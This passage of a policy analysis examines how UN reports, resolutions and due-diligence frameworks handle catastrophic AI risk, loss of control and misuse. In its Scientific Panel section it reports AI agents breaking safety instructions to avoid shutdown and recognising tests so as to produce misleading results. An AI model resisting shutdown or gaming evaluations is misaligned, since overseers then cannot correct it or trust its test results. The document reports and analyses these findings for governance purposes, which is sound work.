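Loss of control came second to last, but this does not show that experts considered it a minor risk. Respondents rated their concern about the next 18 months, which ended in November 2025. A respondent who expected AI systems to escape human control in 2035 and kill millions of people could honestly have ticked "not concerned". The survey also measured concern without separating how probable each harm was from how bad it would be. Disinformation may have come first because it was already common and likely to grow, rather than because respondents thought it worse than a war or a pandemic.

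The fourth row combines crime with terrorism, so a respondent worried about telephone scams and one worried about engineered viruses would have given the same answer. The 72 per cent figure therefore provides almost no information about catastrophic misuse.

In the annex, respondents from outside the Western group averaged 3.28 out of 5 on unintended autonomous actions, compared with 2.95 for those within it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if loss of control were a preoccupation of wealthy countries, as people sometimes say when dismissing it. The gap is small and the sample unrepresentative, however, so the result should not carry much weight.

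### Human rights law and autonomous weapons

At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI came with immediate and long-term risks, "including to human rights" (*Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*). The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI went further and wrote that human rights must be at the centre of AI governance. The body set out five guiding principles, and the one that ties AI governance to the UN Charter and international human rights law had won the strongest support in the consultations, from companies as well as governments and campaigners.

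The report is less clear about what this commitment would require of anyone. The Advisory Body says it applies to all seven recommendations, but these propose a panel, a dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a fund, a data framework and an office. Two mention respecting, protecting and fulfilling human rights, as an aim of sharing good practice and training officials. None identifies a duty that a state would breach by letting a company release a dangerous model. The survey is also inconsistent with the commitment, because it lists "human rights violations" as one of 14 harms, separate from discrimination and mass surveillance, which are themselves human rights matters.

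Participants in the consultations also complained that existing AI frameworks put risks to individuals ahead of risks to society. Placing individual rights at the centre could make that imbalance worse unless somebody explains how rights apply to dangers that everyone shares, and the Advisory Body does not attempt this.

The Advisory Body is far more definite about autonomous weapons. It says that "kill decisions should not be automated through AI" and calls for clear red lines against unlawful uses, including relying on AI to select and attack targets autonomously. It urges states to complete a treaty by 2026, as the Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had asked, and counts 120 states that supported one. Until then, it says, states should require weapons manufacturers to carry out legal and technical reviews.

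This passage specifies the hazard, who must act and what they must not do. The vulnerability approach contributed little to that clarity. The laws of war already limited whom soldiers may attack, and diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons for years, so the Advisory Body could endorse a position that many governments held. There was no comparable position on AI models that help civilians do great damage. On those models, the Advisory Body says only that states should set up "appropriate controls" to keep powerful AI systems from criminals and terrorists, which would not help the government in the power-grid case decide what to do.

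### Why the Advisory Body did not propose an agency

The Secretary-General had invited the Advisory Body to make detailed recommendations on a new international agency for AI, including its functions and a timetable. The members decided not to propose one for the time being, reporting that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. People who commented on the interim report had also pointed out that states would first need treaty obligations for such an agency to enforce. The Advisory Body instead looked for things the UN could achieve within a year.

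It also doubted that the best-known model, the International Atomic Energy Agency, would suit AI. The agency inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Nuclear energy depends on particular materials and large installations, mostly under state control, whereas AI-based weapons might be cheap to build and easy to hide. The comparison is weaker than its supporters suggest, although training the most capable AI models still takes very large computing centres, which are harder to hide.

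The members did leave the possibility open. They described three developments that might justify a stronger institution:

- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said today's systems did not show

These thresholds are the document's most direct treatment of catastrophic risk, and loss of control, which is missing from the table, tops the list. However, reaching a threshold would only be grounds for considering a new body and would not oblige any developer to stop. The thresholds also come with no way to measure whether they have been met, so well-informed people could dispute for years whether there is a "prospect" of uncontrollable systems.

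The Advisory Body acknowledged that waiting for a threat to emerge could mean responding too late. It proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would watch for threats and states would decide whether to begin negotiations. If states did create an agency, it might monitor systems that could threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights. Here the Advisory Body does connect rights with large-scale danger, but only when describing a possible task for an agency it was not proposing.

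Biological research offers a better model for a stopping rule. In 1975, limits on gene-splicing tied the required containment to an experiment's estimated risk, and in effect prohibited some high-risk experiments that nobody could guarantee to contain. A similar rule for AI would require developers to show that a model was controllable before training or releasing it. The Advisory Body mentions the precedent and says that AI research may one day need red lines of this kind, but it doesn't propose any.

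### The Scientific Panel and the Geneva dialogue

Governments acted fairly quickly on the call to monitor AI. According to a timeline from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a political agreement on digital technology, on 22 September 2024, three days after the final report came out. The compact included a commitment to create a scientific panel, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). The fund moved more slowly, and in July 2026 the new panel still described it as a proposal.

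The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Guterres introduced its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, on 1 July at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). He said the Panel was meant to help close the AI knowledge gap and assess the technology's real effects. The same day, the Panel published its first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They came out in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which a United Nations notice scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The Dialogue corresponds to the policy dialogue that the Advisory Body had recommended.

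The Panel treats catastrophic risk as a current scientific concern. It warns that AI capabilities are improving faster than methods for managing their risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Misuse is one route to such outcomes, because advanced systems may let novices do harm that once required expertise. The Panel's examples range from fraud to biotechnology without distinguishing their scale, which was also a weakness of the 2024 table.

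The Panel is more exact about control. It states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal) will follow instructions. It reports that some already violate them, and that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested and producing misleading results. If so, a reassuring safety test may be less reliable than it appears. The Advisory Body's table lacked such findings about mechanisms. The Panel's executive summary does not give the likelihood of a catastrophe or mention extinction.

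The Panel is also more helpful on the power grid. It explains that when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can download the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer then can't see the misuse or stop it. The Panel says it is important to close this gap before such models become capable of threatening national infrastructure. This directs attention to the developer's decision to release the weights, when someone could still prevent an attack on the grid. Keeping a model private does not necessarily solve the problem, since the Panel calls the safeguards on private models insufficient too.

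One of the main headings in the Panel's findings is that AI is transforming human rights, including those of children. The executive summary covers effects on rights mainly alongside harms that are already happening, such as sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. The next paragraph, on catastrophic outcomes, does not use the language of rights. Concentrated power is the main link between rights and catastrophic outcomes, because the Panel warns that it could enable "authoritarian capture" and later connects it with effects on democracy and human rights. The Panel adds that dozens of existing instruments are meant to build ethics and human rights into AI systems, but that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

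When it announced the findings, the United Nations (2026) said that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, and that the Panel's first comprehensive report would follow in 2027. The evidence on control bears on the first of the 2024 thresholds. A government could reasonably argue that if no reliable method exists for controlling highly autonomous systems, and companies are building them anyway, there is already a prospect of systems that people cannot control. The Panel cannot make that argument itself, because its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. A state would have to raise the matter and persuade others to negotiate, and the Advisory Body set no deadline for this.

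## What governments have agreed: resolutions of the Council and the General Assembly

A government that wanted to negotiate about uncontrollable AI would have to build on wording that other governments have already accepted. Since 2019, governments have accepted a good deal of such wording in resolutions of the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly. These resolutions are not binding, but diplomats copy phrases from one into the next, so a danger mentioned in one has a fair chance of appearing in later ones.

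### The Council's series on digital technology

Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea lead a series of Council resolutions called "New and emerging digital technologies and human rights". The Council has adopted one every two years, and each asks for reports or meetings.

| Resolution | Date | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| 41/11 | July 2019 | A study by the Council's Advisory Committee |
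| 47/23 | July 2021 | OHCHR reports on technology companies and on technical standards |
| 53/29 | July 2023 | A survey of UN human rights work on digital technology, and another report on companies |
| 59/11 | July 2025 | A study of what states and companies owe people, and meetings to coordinate the work |

Diplomats reuse wording from earlier resolutions. In resolution 41/11, the UN Human Rights Council (2019) referred to the "possible impacts, opportunities and challenges" of rapid technological change for human rights. By 2023, diplomats had dropped "possible" from this clause and added a reference to the integrity of democratic institutions, but they kept a passage on the benefits of technology almost word for word.

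### What the Council agreed in 2023

The Council adopted resolution 53/29 less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT. The six lead countries had decided to make AI the resolution's new focus, according to Global Partners Digital (2023), a non-governmental organisation that gave them informal comments on the text. The news agency AFP described the resolution as the Council's first look at the development of AI in eNCA's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*.

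The UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023) lists uses of AI that carry serious risks without safeguards. These uses include facial recognition, profiling, predicting people's behaviour, scoring individuals and generating realistic synthetic images. The Council says AI can cause discrimination by reproducing bias, and can intensify misinformation and hate speech, which may lead to violence.

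The Council lists the right to life first among the rights that digital technologies in general put at risk, but omits it from the separate list for AI, which begins with privacy and freedom of expression. The AI list is open-ended, so the omission has no legal effect, but it suggests that the drafters were not thinking of AI as something that could kill large numbers of people. Four months later, B-Tech also left the right to life out of its ten headings.

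The words "catastrophic", "existential", "loss of control", "biological", "general-purpose" and "frontier" do not appear in resolution 53/29. AI scientists and company heads had released their one-sentence statement on extinction about six weeks before the Council adopted the resolution without a vote, so the drafters had probably heard of the idea, although it may have come too late to negotiate. The closest language is in the preamble, where the Council acknowledges that technology may change "at an exponential pace" and that the effects "are not fully understood", and it responded by calling for more analysis.

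The Council's safeguards are broader than the risks it identifies. It draws attention to protecting individuals from harm by "ensuring the safety of artificial intelligence systems", assessing their impact on human rights, enabling humans to oversee them and making someone legally responsible. It also wants training data checked for bias, decisions that people can understand, and regulators with enough power to enforce the rules. It wants companies to carry out human rights due diligence and cooperate in good faith with courts and other complaint procedures.

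The Council "highlights the importance of the need" to respect rights throughout the life of an AI system and lists matters that deserve attention, but it does not tell any particular government to do anything specific. Its requests, which appear in three paragraphs, are all addressed to OHCHR or its head.

The Council stresses in the resolution that certain uses of AI "present an unacceptable risk to human rights". This is the beginnings of a rule for stopping such uses, but the resolution does not specify which uses it means or who should stop them.

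### The mapping report and the search for gaps

In resolution 53/29, the Council asked OHCHR, among other things, to map the work and recommendations of the Council, the treaty bodies, the special procedures and OHCHR itself, identify gaps, and recommend ways to address them. In the resulting 2024 report, A/HRC/56/45, OHCHR found that the bodies had covered seven themes, including surveillance and discrimination, and blamed the gaps in protection on poor implementation.

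The design of this exercise made catastrophic risks easy to miss. If UN bodies have issued 50 recommendations on surveillance, a survey of their work can show that governments have ignored most of them. But it can show that nobody has considered engineered pathogens only if it compares the UN's work with an outside list of AI dangers. The Council's request to identify gaps would have allowed OHCHR to make this comparison, but did not require it.

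When South Korea's ambassador introduced the next resolution, 59/11, he described the remaining gaps and challenges as poor coordination, overlaps and contradictions, and insufficient implementation (UN Human Rights Council, *Summary record of the 31st meeting*, 2025). These are real problems, but they concern how institutions do their existing work. In line with his diagnosis, the resolution asked for more coordination.

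### What changed in 2025

The Council adopted resolution 59/11 on 7 July 2025, again without a vote, according to the catalogue entry for the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025). Forty countries had sponsored the draft when it was submitted, according to its list of sponsors, but the United States and China had not. The draft opened with nearly the same sentences as the 2023 resolution.

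The Council commissioned regular meetings of UN human rights bodies and other UN organisations working on digital technology. It asked OHCHR to write a study clarifying the obligations of states and the responsibilities of companies at each stage of a technology's life, which became report A/HRC/62/33. It also commissioned a meeting for governments, companies, academics and campaigners to exchange good practices. The estimated cost of the meetings and the study was $107,200.

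Chile's delegate welcomed the text's reaffirmation of the Guiding Principles and said businesses should build human rights protection into technology "by design and by default". The delegate also praised the language on technology-facilitated gender-based violence.

The most important change for catastrophic risk, which Czechia pointed out, was probably the Council's adoption of a call from General Assembly resolution 78/213 to refrain from using AI applications that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law. In 2023 the Council had only described some applications as unacceptable. The new text still doesn't specify which applications it covers.

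Seven delegations spoke about the draft, and none mentioned extinction, weapons of mass destruction or frontier AI. Brazil worried about elections, extremism and disinformation. Chile's delegate referred to the "abusive or uncontrolled use" of technology, but in context she seems to have meant people using technology without proper rules rather than loss of control over AI.

### The General Assembly's resolutions

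The General Assembly adopted its own resolution, 78/213, *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies*, in December 2023. It covers online abuse, censorship, disinformation and unequal access to the internet. None of the six catastrophic-risk terms appears in the preamble or the first 18 paragraphs after it. The word "systemic" does appear there, but it refers to discrimination, not cascading failures.

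This resolution also shows that a text can be specific without mentioning catastrophe. The Assembly urges states not to interfere with encryption, and calls on them to use targeted surveillance technology only where this is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A government that banned encrypted messages would clearly be going against the resolution. The Assembly is much softer on legislation to protect people's rights in the digital world generally, which it asks states "to consider developing or maintaining". Diplomats had argued about surveillance for a decade by then, which probably helped them find precise wording.

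Resolution 80/215 is the successor to 78/213. In October 2025 the diplomats leading the revision told outside organisations which eight elements they wanted to add, according to Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights group. These covered AI's role in promoting and protecting rights, disinformation, the protection of children, safeguards against the misuse of biometrics and facial recognition, existing UN agreements, internet access, gender, and the participation of people outside government. Catastrophic risk was not among them. A list from the start of a negotiation does not settle the final wording, but it shows where the diplomats leading the revision thought the existing text was out of date.

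The Assembly's best-known AI resolution is 78/265, of March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The United States drafted it, more than 120 other countries backed it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to the UN's news service (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The resolution includes a call to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 welcomed that call in its statement *UN* and urged governments to turn it into bans, for instance on emotion recognition.

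General Assembly resolution 78/265 puts more emphasis on safety than the Council's series of resolutions does. The Assembly ends its list of risks with accidents and threats from malicious actors, and encourages testing systems before they are used. Both points could apply to an AI model that helps someone make a pathogen, although the Assembly does not give that example or specify how large an accident it means.

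The Assembly limited resolution 78/265 to AI "in the non-military domain", which excludes autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command. Diplomats discuss those separately in disarmament meetings. The resolution still covers a commercial chatbot that helps a terrorist, and a company's model that its developers can no longer control, because both are civilian systems. General-purpose models that a company sells to both hospitals and armies are harder to classify, because the resolution would cover the hospitals' use but not the armies' use of the same model.

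### The Council's texts of 2026

At its 62nd session, in June and July 2026, the Council adopted a resolution on disinformation. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression* describes the Council's concern that generative AI lets people create and spread convincing falsehoods at unprecedented speed and scale. In the preamble, the UN Human Rights Council (2026) recalled 78/265, the General Assembly's resolution on safe AI. A UN Geneva press release (2026) also records a resolution on women's access to digital and cybersecurity work.

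Many governments at that session worried mainly about being left behind. China's ambassador read a statement on behalf of 65 countries about using AI to improve accessibility for disabled and older people and to narrow development gaps between countries, according to *China delivers joint statement on AI accessibility at UN Human Rights Council* (Zhang, 2026). A country whose hospitals cannot afford AI tools may reasonably care more about getting them than about a future system escaping human control.

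The Council's 63rd session opened on 7 September with the High Commissioner's speech on existential risk. The same day, Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that countries had brought competing proposals on AI to the session. On 6 October the Council adopted what the press called its first resolution on AI. That description is accurate if it means the first resolution devoted to AI, since earlier resolutions in the series dealt with AI as part of digital technology.

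Egypt led the new resolution with Bangladesh and countries from several regions. It prioritizes the right to development, decent work, and cultural and linguistic diversity, according to El Balad's *مصر تقود مبادرة لاعتماد أول قرار بمجلس حقوق الإنسان حول الذكاء الاصطناعي*. It also stresses technical help for developing countries, including technology transfer on agreed terms.

The Council wants AI systems to comply with international law from production to use, and wants a human to oversee any decision involving AI, according to Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI*. Swissinfo reports that the Council also wants a ban on any application that fails to respect human rights. If this summary is exact, the call goes further than earlier texts. But the journalist could have shortened the familiar call to refrain from using AI that cannot comply, which is weaker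 because it asks users to hold back and does not ask governments to prohibit anything.

None of these accounts reports any reference to existential risk, loss of control or mass-casualty weapons. La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026) leads with harm to individuals. News summaries leave things out, so the preamble could contain a phrase about severe risks. But the High Commissioner had talked to the same governments about human extinction only a month before, and a journalist would probably have noticed if those governments had taken up the theme.

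The session produced 38 resolutions and decisions, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam actively contributes to UN Human Rights Council’s 63rd session* (2026). One was a Chinese text on accessibility, adopted by consensus on 5 October, which describes AI as both an opportunity and a challenge (Global Times, *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all*, 2026). A second new resolution dealt with the rights of women and girls in digital settings. The Swiss government described the whole session as focused on AI in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *The impact of AI on human rights* (2026). Judging by the reported resolutions, the focus was on other risks and on AI's benefits.

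### How consensus shapes the wording

A small group of countries usually drafts a Council resolution, invites other delegations to comment, and revises the text until it expects nobody to object strongly enough to demand a vote. Any Council member can demand one, and a resolution needs only a majority to pass, but sponsors try hard to avoid a vote because a text that passes without opposition carries more political weight.

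States can object to a resolution and still let it pass by consensus. China and India dissociated themselves from the consensus on 53/29 but did not call a vote, according to RTBF's *L’ONU adopte une résolution sur l’intelligence artificielle et les droits humains*. China complained of "controversial" elements without identifying them. In 2025 China joined the consensus on 59/11, but objected to language in the text that countries had not agreed on and to the rules on which non-governmental organisations could attend a meeting.

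Most of the bargaining takes place before the public session. Of the 28 texts that the Council adopted at its 62nd session, 25 passed by consensus. None of the 20 written amendments to the session's drafts succeeded, as the Council rejected nine and their sponsors withdrew the other 11, according to Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026). A country that wants the word "catastrophic" in a resolution therefore needs to persuade the drafters early, because it is unlikely to add the word later by amendment.

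Czechia welcomed the reference in resolution 59/11 to a human rights-based approach "at least in the preamble", which suggests that it wanted the phrase in the operative paragraphs, where the Council sets out what it wants done. The phrase was also in the preamble in 2023. Germany thanked the sponsors for keeping costs down, so money also affected the text. At the same session the Council expressed concern about a letter in which the High Commissioner warned that a cash crisis made some of its requests impossible to carry out in 2025 or 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council concludes fifty-ninth regular session* (2025). Any new study of AI catastrophe would have needed a share of those limited funds.

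Existential risk may be absent from these resolutions because the drafters never proposed it, rather than because consensus drafting removed it. There is no public record of a country trying to add it and failing. The lead countries had other priorities, and the diplomats who handle human rights in Geneva are rarely the officials who follow AI safety research.

A proposed resolution on human extinction could meet much the same objection that Britain raised in July 2026, when it forced a vote on renewing the mandate of an expert on "international solidarity". According to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *33rd Meeting*, Britain's delegate argued that turning broad political principles into rights would "dilute" the clarity of human rights law, which rests on the rights of individuals. Japan agreed that the subject fell outside the Council's mandate. The objection would be weaker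 against a resolution on extinction, because the right to life is already in the Covenant, whereas Britain complained that solidarity had no settled place in international law.

### Broad agreement or empty commitment

The case for broad wording is that it gets every government to accept a principle that campaigners and officials can use later. The best example is the call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. The Assembly included it in resolutions in December 2023 and March 2024. A version in a 2025 Council resolution on human rights defenders covered the "use or transfer" of such technologies, including spyware, according to ISHR's *HRC58 states adopt substantive resolution on human rights defenders emerging technologies*. Three months later, the call appeared in resolution 59/11. If the first drafters had insisted on naming prohibited products, they might have got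 no agreement.

In November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a draft on AI governance over objections from the United States and the European Union. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, so fewer than half of the countries taking part supported it. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) attributes the split to disagreement over the UN's role in discussing AI, even though the draft covered only non-military uses. A consensus text with weaker wording may well have more influence.

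The case against broad wording is that governments can accept it without changing what they do. Suppose a company is about to release an AI model that, in tests, helped people with no scientific training work out how to grow a dangerous virus. An official in the company's home country looks up the resolutions to see what her government has agreed to. She learns from resolution 53/29 that AI systems should be safe and that due diligence matters, but not how much help is too much, or whether her government should have seen the test results or should delay the release.

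She then tries the call to refrain from using AI that is impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law. This doesn't help either, because most people would use the model for homework and office work, so it is clearly possible to operate lawfully. The Assembly's addition about "undue risks" fits the case better, but the company will say that its risk is reasonable given the benefits, and nothing in the resolution helps her answer that. The call also concerns the use of AI, while her problem is the model's release. The Council's wording on the transfer of technologies would be more useful, but it comes from a resolution about protecting human rights defenders.

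Broad wording works tolerably well for surveillance and discrimination. Courts and regulators have spent decades working out what privacy and equal treatment require, so even a vague reference to those rights invokes a lot of detailed law. A reference to "safety" invokes much less when the danger is a model that helps to make weapons, because there is no comparable body of decisions on how governments should handle one. The breadth that makes the resolutions flexible is therefore a bigger drawback for catastrophic risks. Governments could still reduce this drawback without giving up consensus. For example, they could ask OHCHR to study which test results should lead a state to delay a model's release, as the Council has commissioned reports on more politically difficult subjects.

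The 2026 resolution gives OHCHR an opportunity to raise catastrophic risk, even if the governments that asked for its report did not mention that risk. OHCHR is due to report within a year of the resolution's adoption, and the Council plans to discuss AI in June 2027.

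## Due diligence: how severity is ranked and systemic harm is counted

In several resolutions, governments have asked companies to carry out human rights due diligence, but have not explained how. The official who wanted to know whether to delay a model that helps people grow a dangerous virus can also consult the Guiding Principles, which set out due diligence for companies and include a rule for deciding which harms to deal with first. That rule gives surprisingly high priority to catastrophic risks, at least before their likelihood is considered.

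### From finding a harm to reporting on it

The UN drafted its *Guidance on Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2023) for its own agencies. The guidance has five steps: embedding, identifying and assessing, taking action, tracking, and communicating. The Guiding Principles set much the same expectations for companies.

A company about to release a general-purpose AI model would first embed due diligence by putting a senior manager in charge of it, with enough authority to delay the release. Staff would then identify harms the model could cause people, including ones that have not happened yet. The company would act on what they found, check whether its measures worked, and publish an account. It would repeat these steps when the model or its uses changed.

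Companies should consult the people their products may affect. Nobody can consult the victims of a future pandemic, but under the official commentary on Principle 18, a company should consider alternatives where consultation is impossible, such as asking credible independent experts. A developer could therefore consult virologists and still be doing due diligence in the ordinary sense.

What a company must do about a harm depends on how the company is connected to it. A company causes harm if it screens its own job applicants with biased software. It contributes to harm if it sells the software to another employer while knowing about the bias. A harm can also be only linked to the company's product, for example when a customer misuses the product in a way the company did nothing to encourage. A company should stop causing or contributing to harm. If a harm is only linked to its product, it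 should use whatever influence it has over the people responsible. When a model helps a terrorist, the developer might have contributed to the harm or might only be linked to it, depending largely on what the developer knew and which safeguards it left out.

### How the Guiding Principles rank harms

Under Principle 14, the effort a company should put into due diligence depends partly on the severity of the harm it might do. The commentary defines severity as "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the harm is, scope is how many people it affects, and irremediable character is about whether those people can be restored to a situation at least as good as before. A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. For example, torture is severe even if it affects only one person.

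Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The second criterion applies particularly well to loss of control, because engineers may be able to correct a model before it copies itself to other people's computers but not afterwards.

In ranking harms, the Guiding Principles count everyone affected, whereas ordinary corporate risk management measures danger to the business. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, its loss is the same whether ten thousand people die or ten million.

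Under the commentary on Principle 24, a company judges severity relative to the other harms it has identified. It can therefore rank a pandemic first only if it has identified one as a potential harm, and B-Tech's taxonomy would not have prompted it to do so.

### A biased hiring tool and a possible pandemic

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose model that employers use to screen a million job applications a year. The model is biased and wrongly rejects 20,000 women. The company has measured this, so the harm is certain. Experts also tell the company that its model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody will start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a pandemic.

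| | Biased hiring tool | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Loss of a fair chance at a job | Death |
| People affected | 20,000 a year | 10 million |
| Can the company put it right? | Largely, by reviewing applications and paying compensation | No |
| Probability each year | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |

The pandemic is more severe on all three grounds, so it comes first. The last row doesn't affect the ranking, because probability is not part of the definition of severity. Left to themselves, most companies would probably reverse the order, since rejected applicants complain and sue, while the pandemic may never happen.

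A more familiar method is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability. A 1 in 10,000 annual chance of ten million deaths gives an expected 1,000 deaths a year. The hiring bias would outweigh this only if 20 wrongful rejections were worse than a death, which hardly anyone believes. The two methods agree here, but they would rank the harms differently if the probability of the deaths were low enough.

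| Yearly chance of the pandemic | Expected deaths a year | Wrongful rejections per expected death | First by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | Pandemic |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 2,000 | Pandemic |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 2 million | Pandemic |

At one in a million, the company would have to decide whether 2,000 unfair rejections are as bad as one death, and reasonable people could disagree. At one in a billion, most people would surely want it to fix the hiring tool first, but the severity test ranks the pandemic first in every row.

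The ranking also doesn't settle how to spend money, because the severity test ranks harms, not the actions a company could take to reduce them. Suppose $1 million would either remove the hiring bias completely or halve the chance of a pandemic from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Halving the chance would save an expected 500 lives a year, so the biosecurity work is the better use of the money. But once the company has done that work, another $1 million might reduce the remaining chance by only a thousandth, saving an expected half a life a year. Fixing the hiring tool then looks like the better use of the money, even though the pandemic is still the more severe harm.

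### Very small and unknown probabilities

In its 2012 interpretive guide to the Guiding Principles, OHCHR wrote that a low probability does not offset a high severity, and that severity is paramount. This makes sense for the companies OHCHR probably had in mind. Otherwise, a mining company that hires armed guards could put off training them because a shooting is unlikely. The chance of a shooting might be one in fifty, and the company could estimate it from what has happened at other mines. OHCHR did not set a minimum probability below which a company may ignore a possible harm, and such a minimum was hardly necessary for mines.

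Catastrophic AI risks do need a minimum probability. Without one, anybody could make an imaginary disaster large enough to take priority over harm that is certain, even if its probability were one in a trillion. But a poorly chosen minimum would be just as bad. If companies could ignore anything less likely than 1 in 10,000 a year, the company in the example could drop the pandemic from its list by revising the estimate to 1 in 11,000, even though it would still expect about 900 deaths a year.

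Often nobody knows the probability. The UN Global Compact, the UN's voluntary initiative for businesses, advises companies that many emerging technologies, including generative models and agentic AI, are still untested at scale and that their reliability and security risks are not fully understood. If one expert puts the yearly chance of the pandemic at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 1 million, expected deaths range from 10,000 a year to 10. Averaging the two probabilities gives about 1 in 2,000, almost all of which comes from the higher estimate. The Guiding Principles don't specify whether the company should average the estimates, assume the worst credible one or wait for better evidence.

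A test result could partly replace the missing probability. For example, companies could agree not to release a model if it makes untrained volunteers much better at growing a harmless virus than a search engine does. They could apply that rule without agreeing on the odds of a pandemic. According to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*, High Commissioner Volker Türk called for something along these lines in September 2026, asking frontier companies to carry out due diligence that incorporates agreed safety standards.

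Extinction is also hard to rank this way. If scope is the number of people affected, a disaster that kills 99 per cent of humanity is nearly as severe as one that kills everybody, since the difference is only about 80 million deaths out of 8 billion. People who worry about extinction tend to think the difference is enormous, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants. The criterion of irremediable character captures a little of this. But under the Guiding Principles, a company owes remedy to people it has harmed, and it is hard to see how they could include people who will never be born.

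### BSR's assessment of generative AI

BSR applied the Guiding Principles to the whole generative AI industry in February 2025. BSR is a non-profit that advises companies, and its members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Few companies have published full human rights assessments of their AI products, so outsiders have had little chance to see how the method works in practice.

BSR drew on desk research, interviews with people throughout the industry and outside it, and confidential assessments of generative AI products that it had carried out over two years. The assessments gave BSR access to products that outside researchers rarely see, but readers cannot check them, and BSR, as a consultancy, has a commercial interest in staying on good terms with its members.

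BSR's method follows the Guiding Principles fairly closely. BSR identifies effects on people, consults those affected and others with relevant knowledge, sets priorities, and decides what each company should do. It sorts the industry into suppliers of data, developers of foundation models, downstream developers who build products on those models, deployers who offer the products to the public, and individual users. A company can belong to several groups, and BSR counts OpenAI as a data supplier, a developer and a deployer. The assessment excludes suppliers of hardware and infrastructure.

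BSR found that one company can rarely deal with a harm alone. To stop a chatbot producing hate speech, one company may need to clean the training data, another to retrain the model and a third to improve the product's filters. Mistakes in the data are especially expensive to fix because the model has to be retrained. The companies closest to the users may understand the risks best, but they are often small and lack the money or skills to act. BSR also recommends that when several companies share responsibility for a harm, the victim should have a single point of contact, so that the companies cannot blame each other.

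The assessment covers six categories of salient risk, meaning the risks that matter most for people's rights:

- equality and non-discrimination
- access to information
- privacy
- economic, social and cultural rights
- bodily integrity
- freedom of thought and opinion

Catastrophic misuse has no category of its own. A model's help with a biological weapon would most naturally come under bodily integrity. But that heading covers both one person's injury and an epidemic, so it does not help a developer decide what to address first. Given the severity test, there is a strong case for giving dangers to millions of lives a separate heading.

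BSR says that comprehensive risk mitigation at the level of the foundation model "may not be possible or appropriate", because the developer does not yet know how people will use the model. This is reasonable for bias, since the same model may produce fair results in a translation service and unfair ones in a hiring tool. Applying the finding to weapons would be risky, because the developer can predict the dangerous use well before anyone builds a product. The developer can also remove some material on pathogens from the training data and test the finished model, whereas a small company that uses the model for customer service can do neither. BSR's finding is limited to "comprehensive" mitigation, so it does not rule out targeted measures like these, and a developer should not read it as permission to leave everything to its customers.

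### Two UN reports on buyers and builders

The Council received two reports on companies and AI at its 59th session, in June and July 2025. One came from the Working Group on Business and Human Rights, whose independent experts the Council appoints, and the other from OHCHR.

*Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, covers states and businesses that buy or use AI without developing it. The Working Group received more than 75 written submissions. The report focuses on "narrow AI", or systems built for specific tasks, such as sorting benefit claims. Most frontier AI falls outside the main analysis because frontier models are general-purpose and the report does not directly cover AI development. The Working Group did note that human rights duties apply at every stage of a system's life.

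The Working Group cites the Bletchley Declaration only in a footnote. It lists the declaration with several UN resolutions and describes such initiatives as largely aimed at applying human rights law to the use of AI. That description leaves out the declaration's most unusual element, its warning of catastrophic harm.

The experts are more useful on gaps in binding law, pointing out that the European Union's AI Act lets companies export systems banned inside the Union. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty in the field, exempts national security and defence and lets each party decide how far to apply its measures to private companies. A government worried about a dangerous model could therefore join the treaty without gaining much power over the company that built it.

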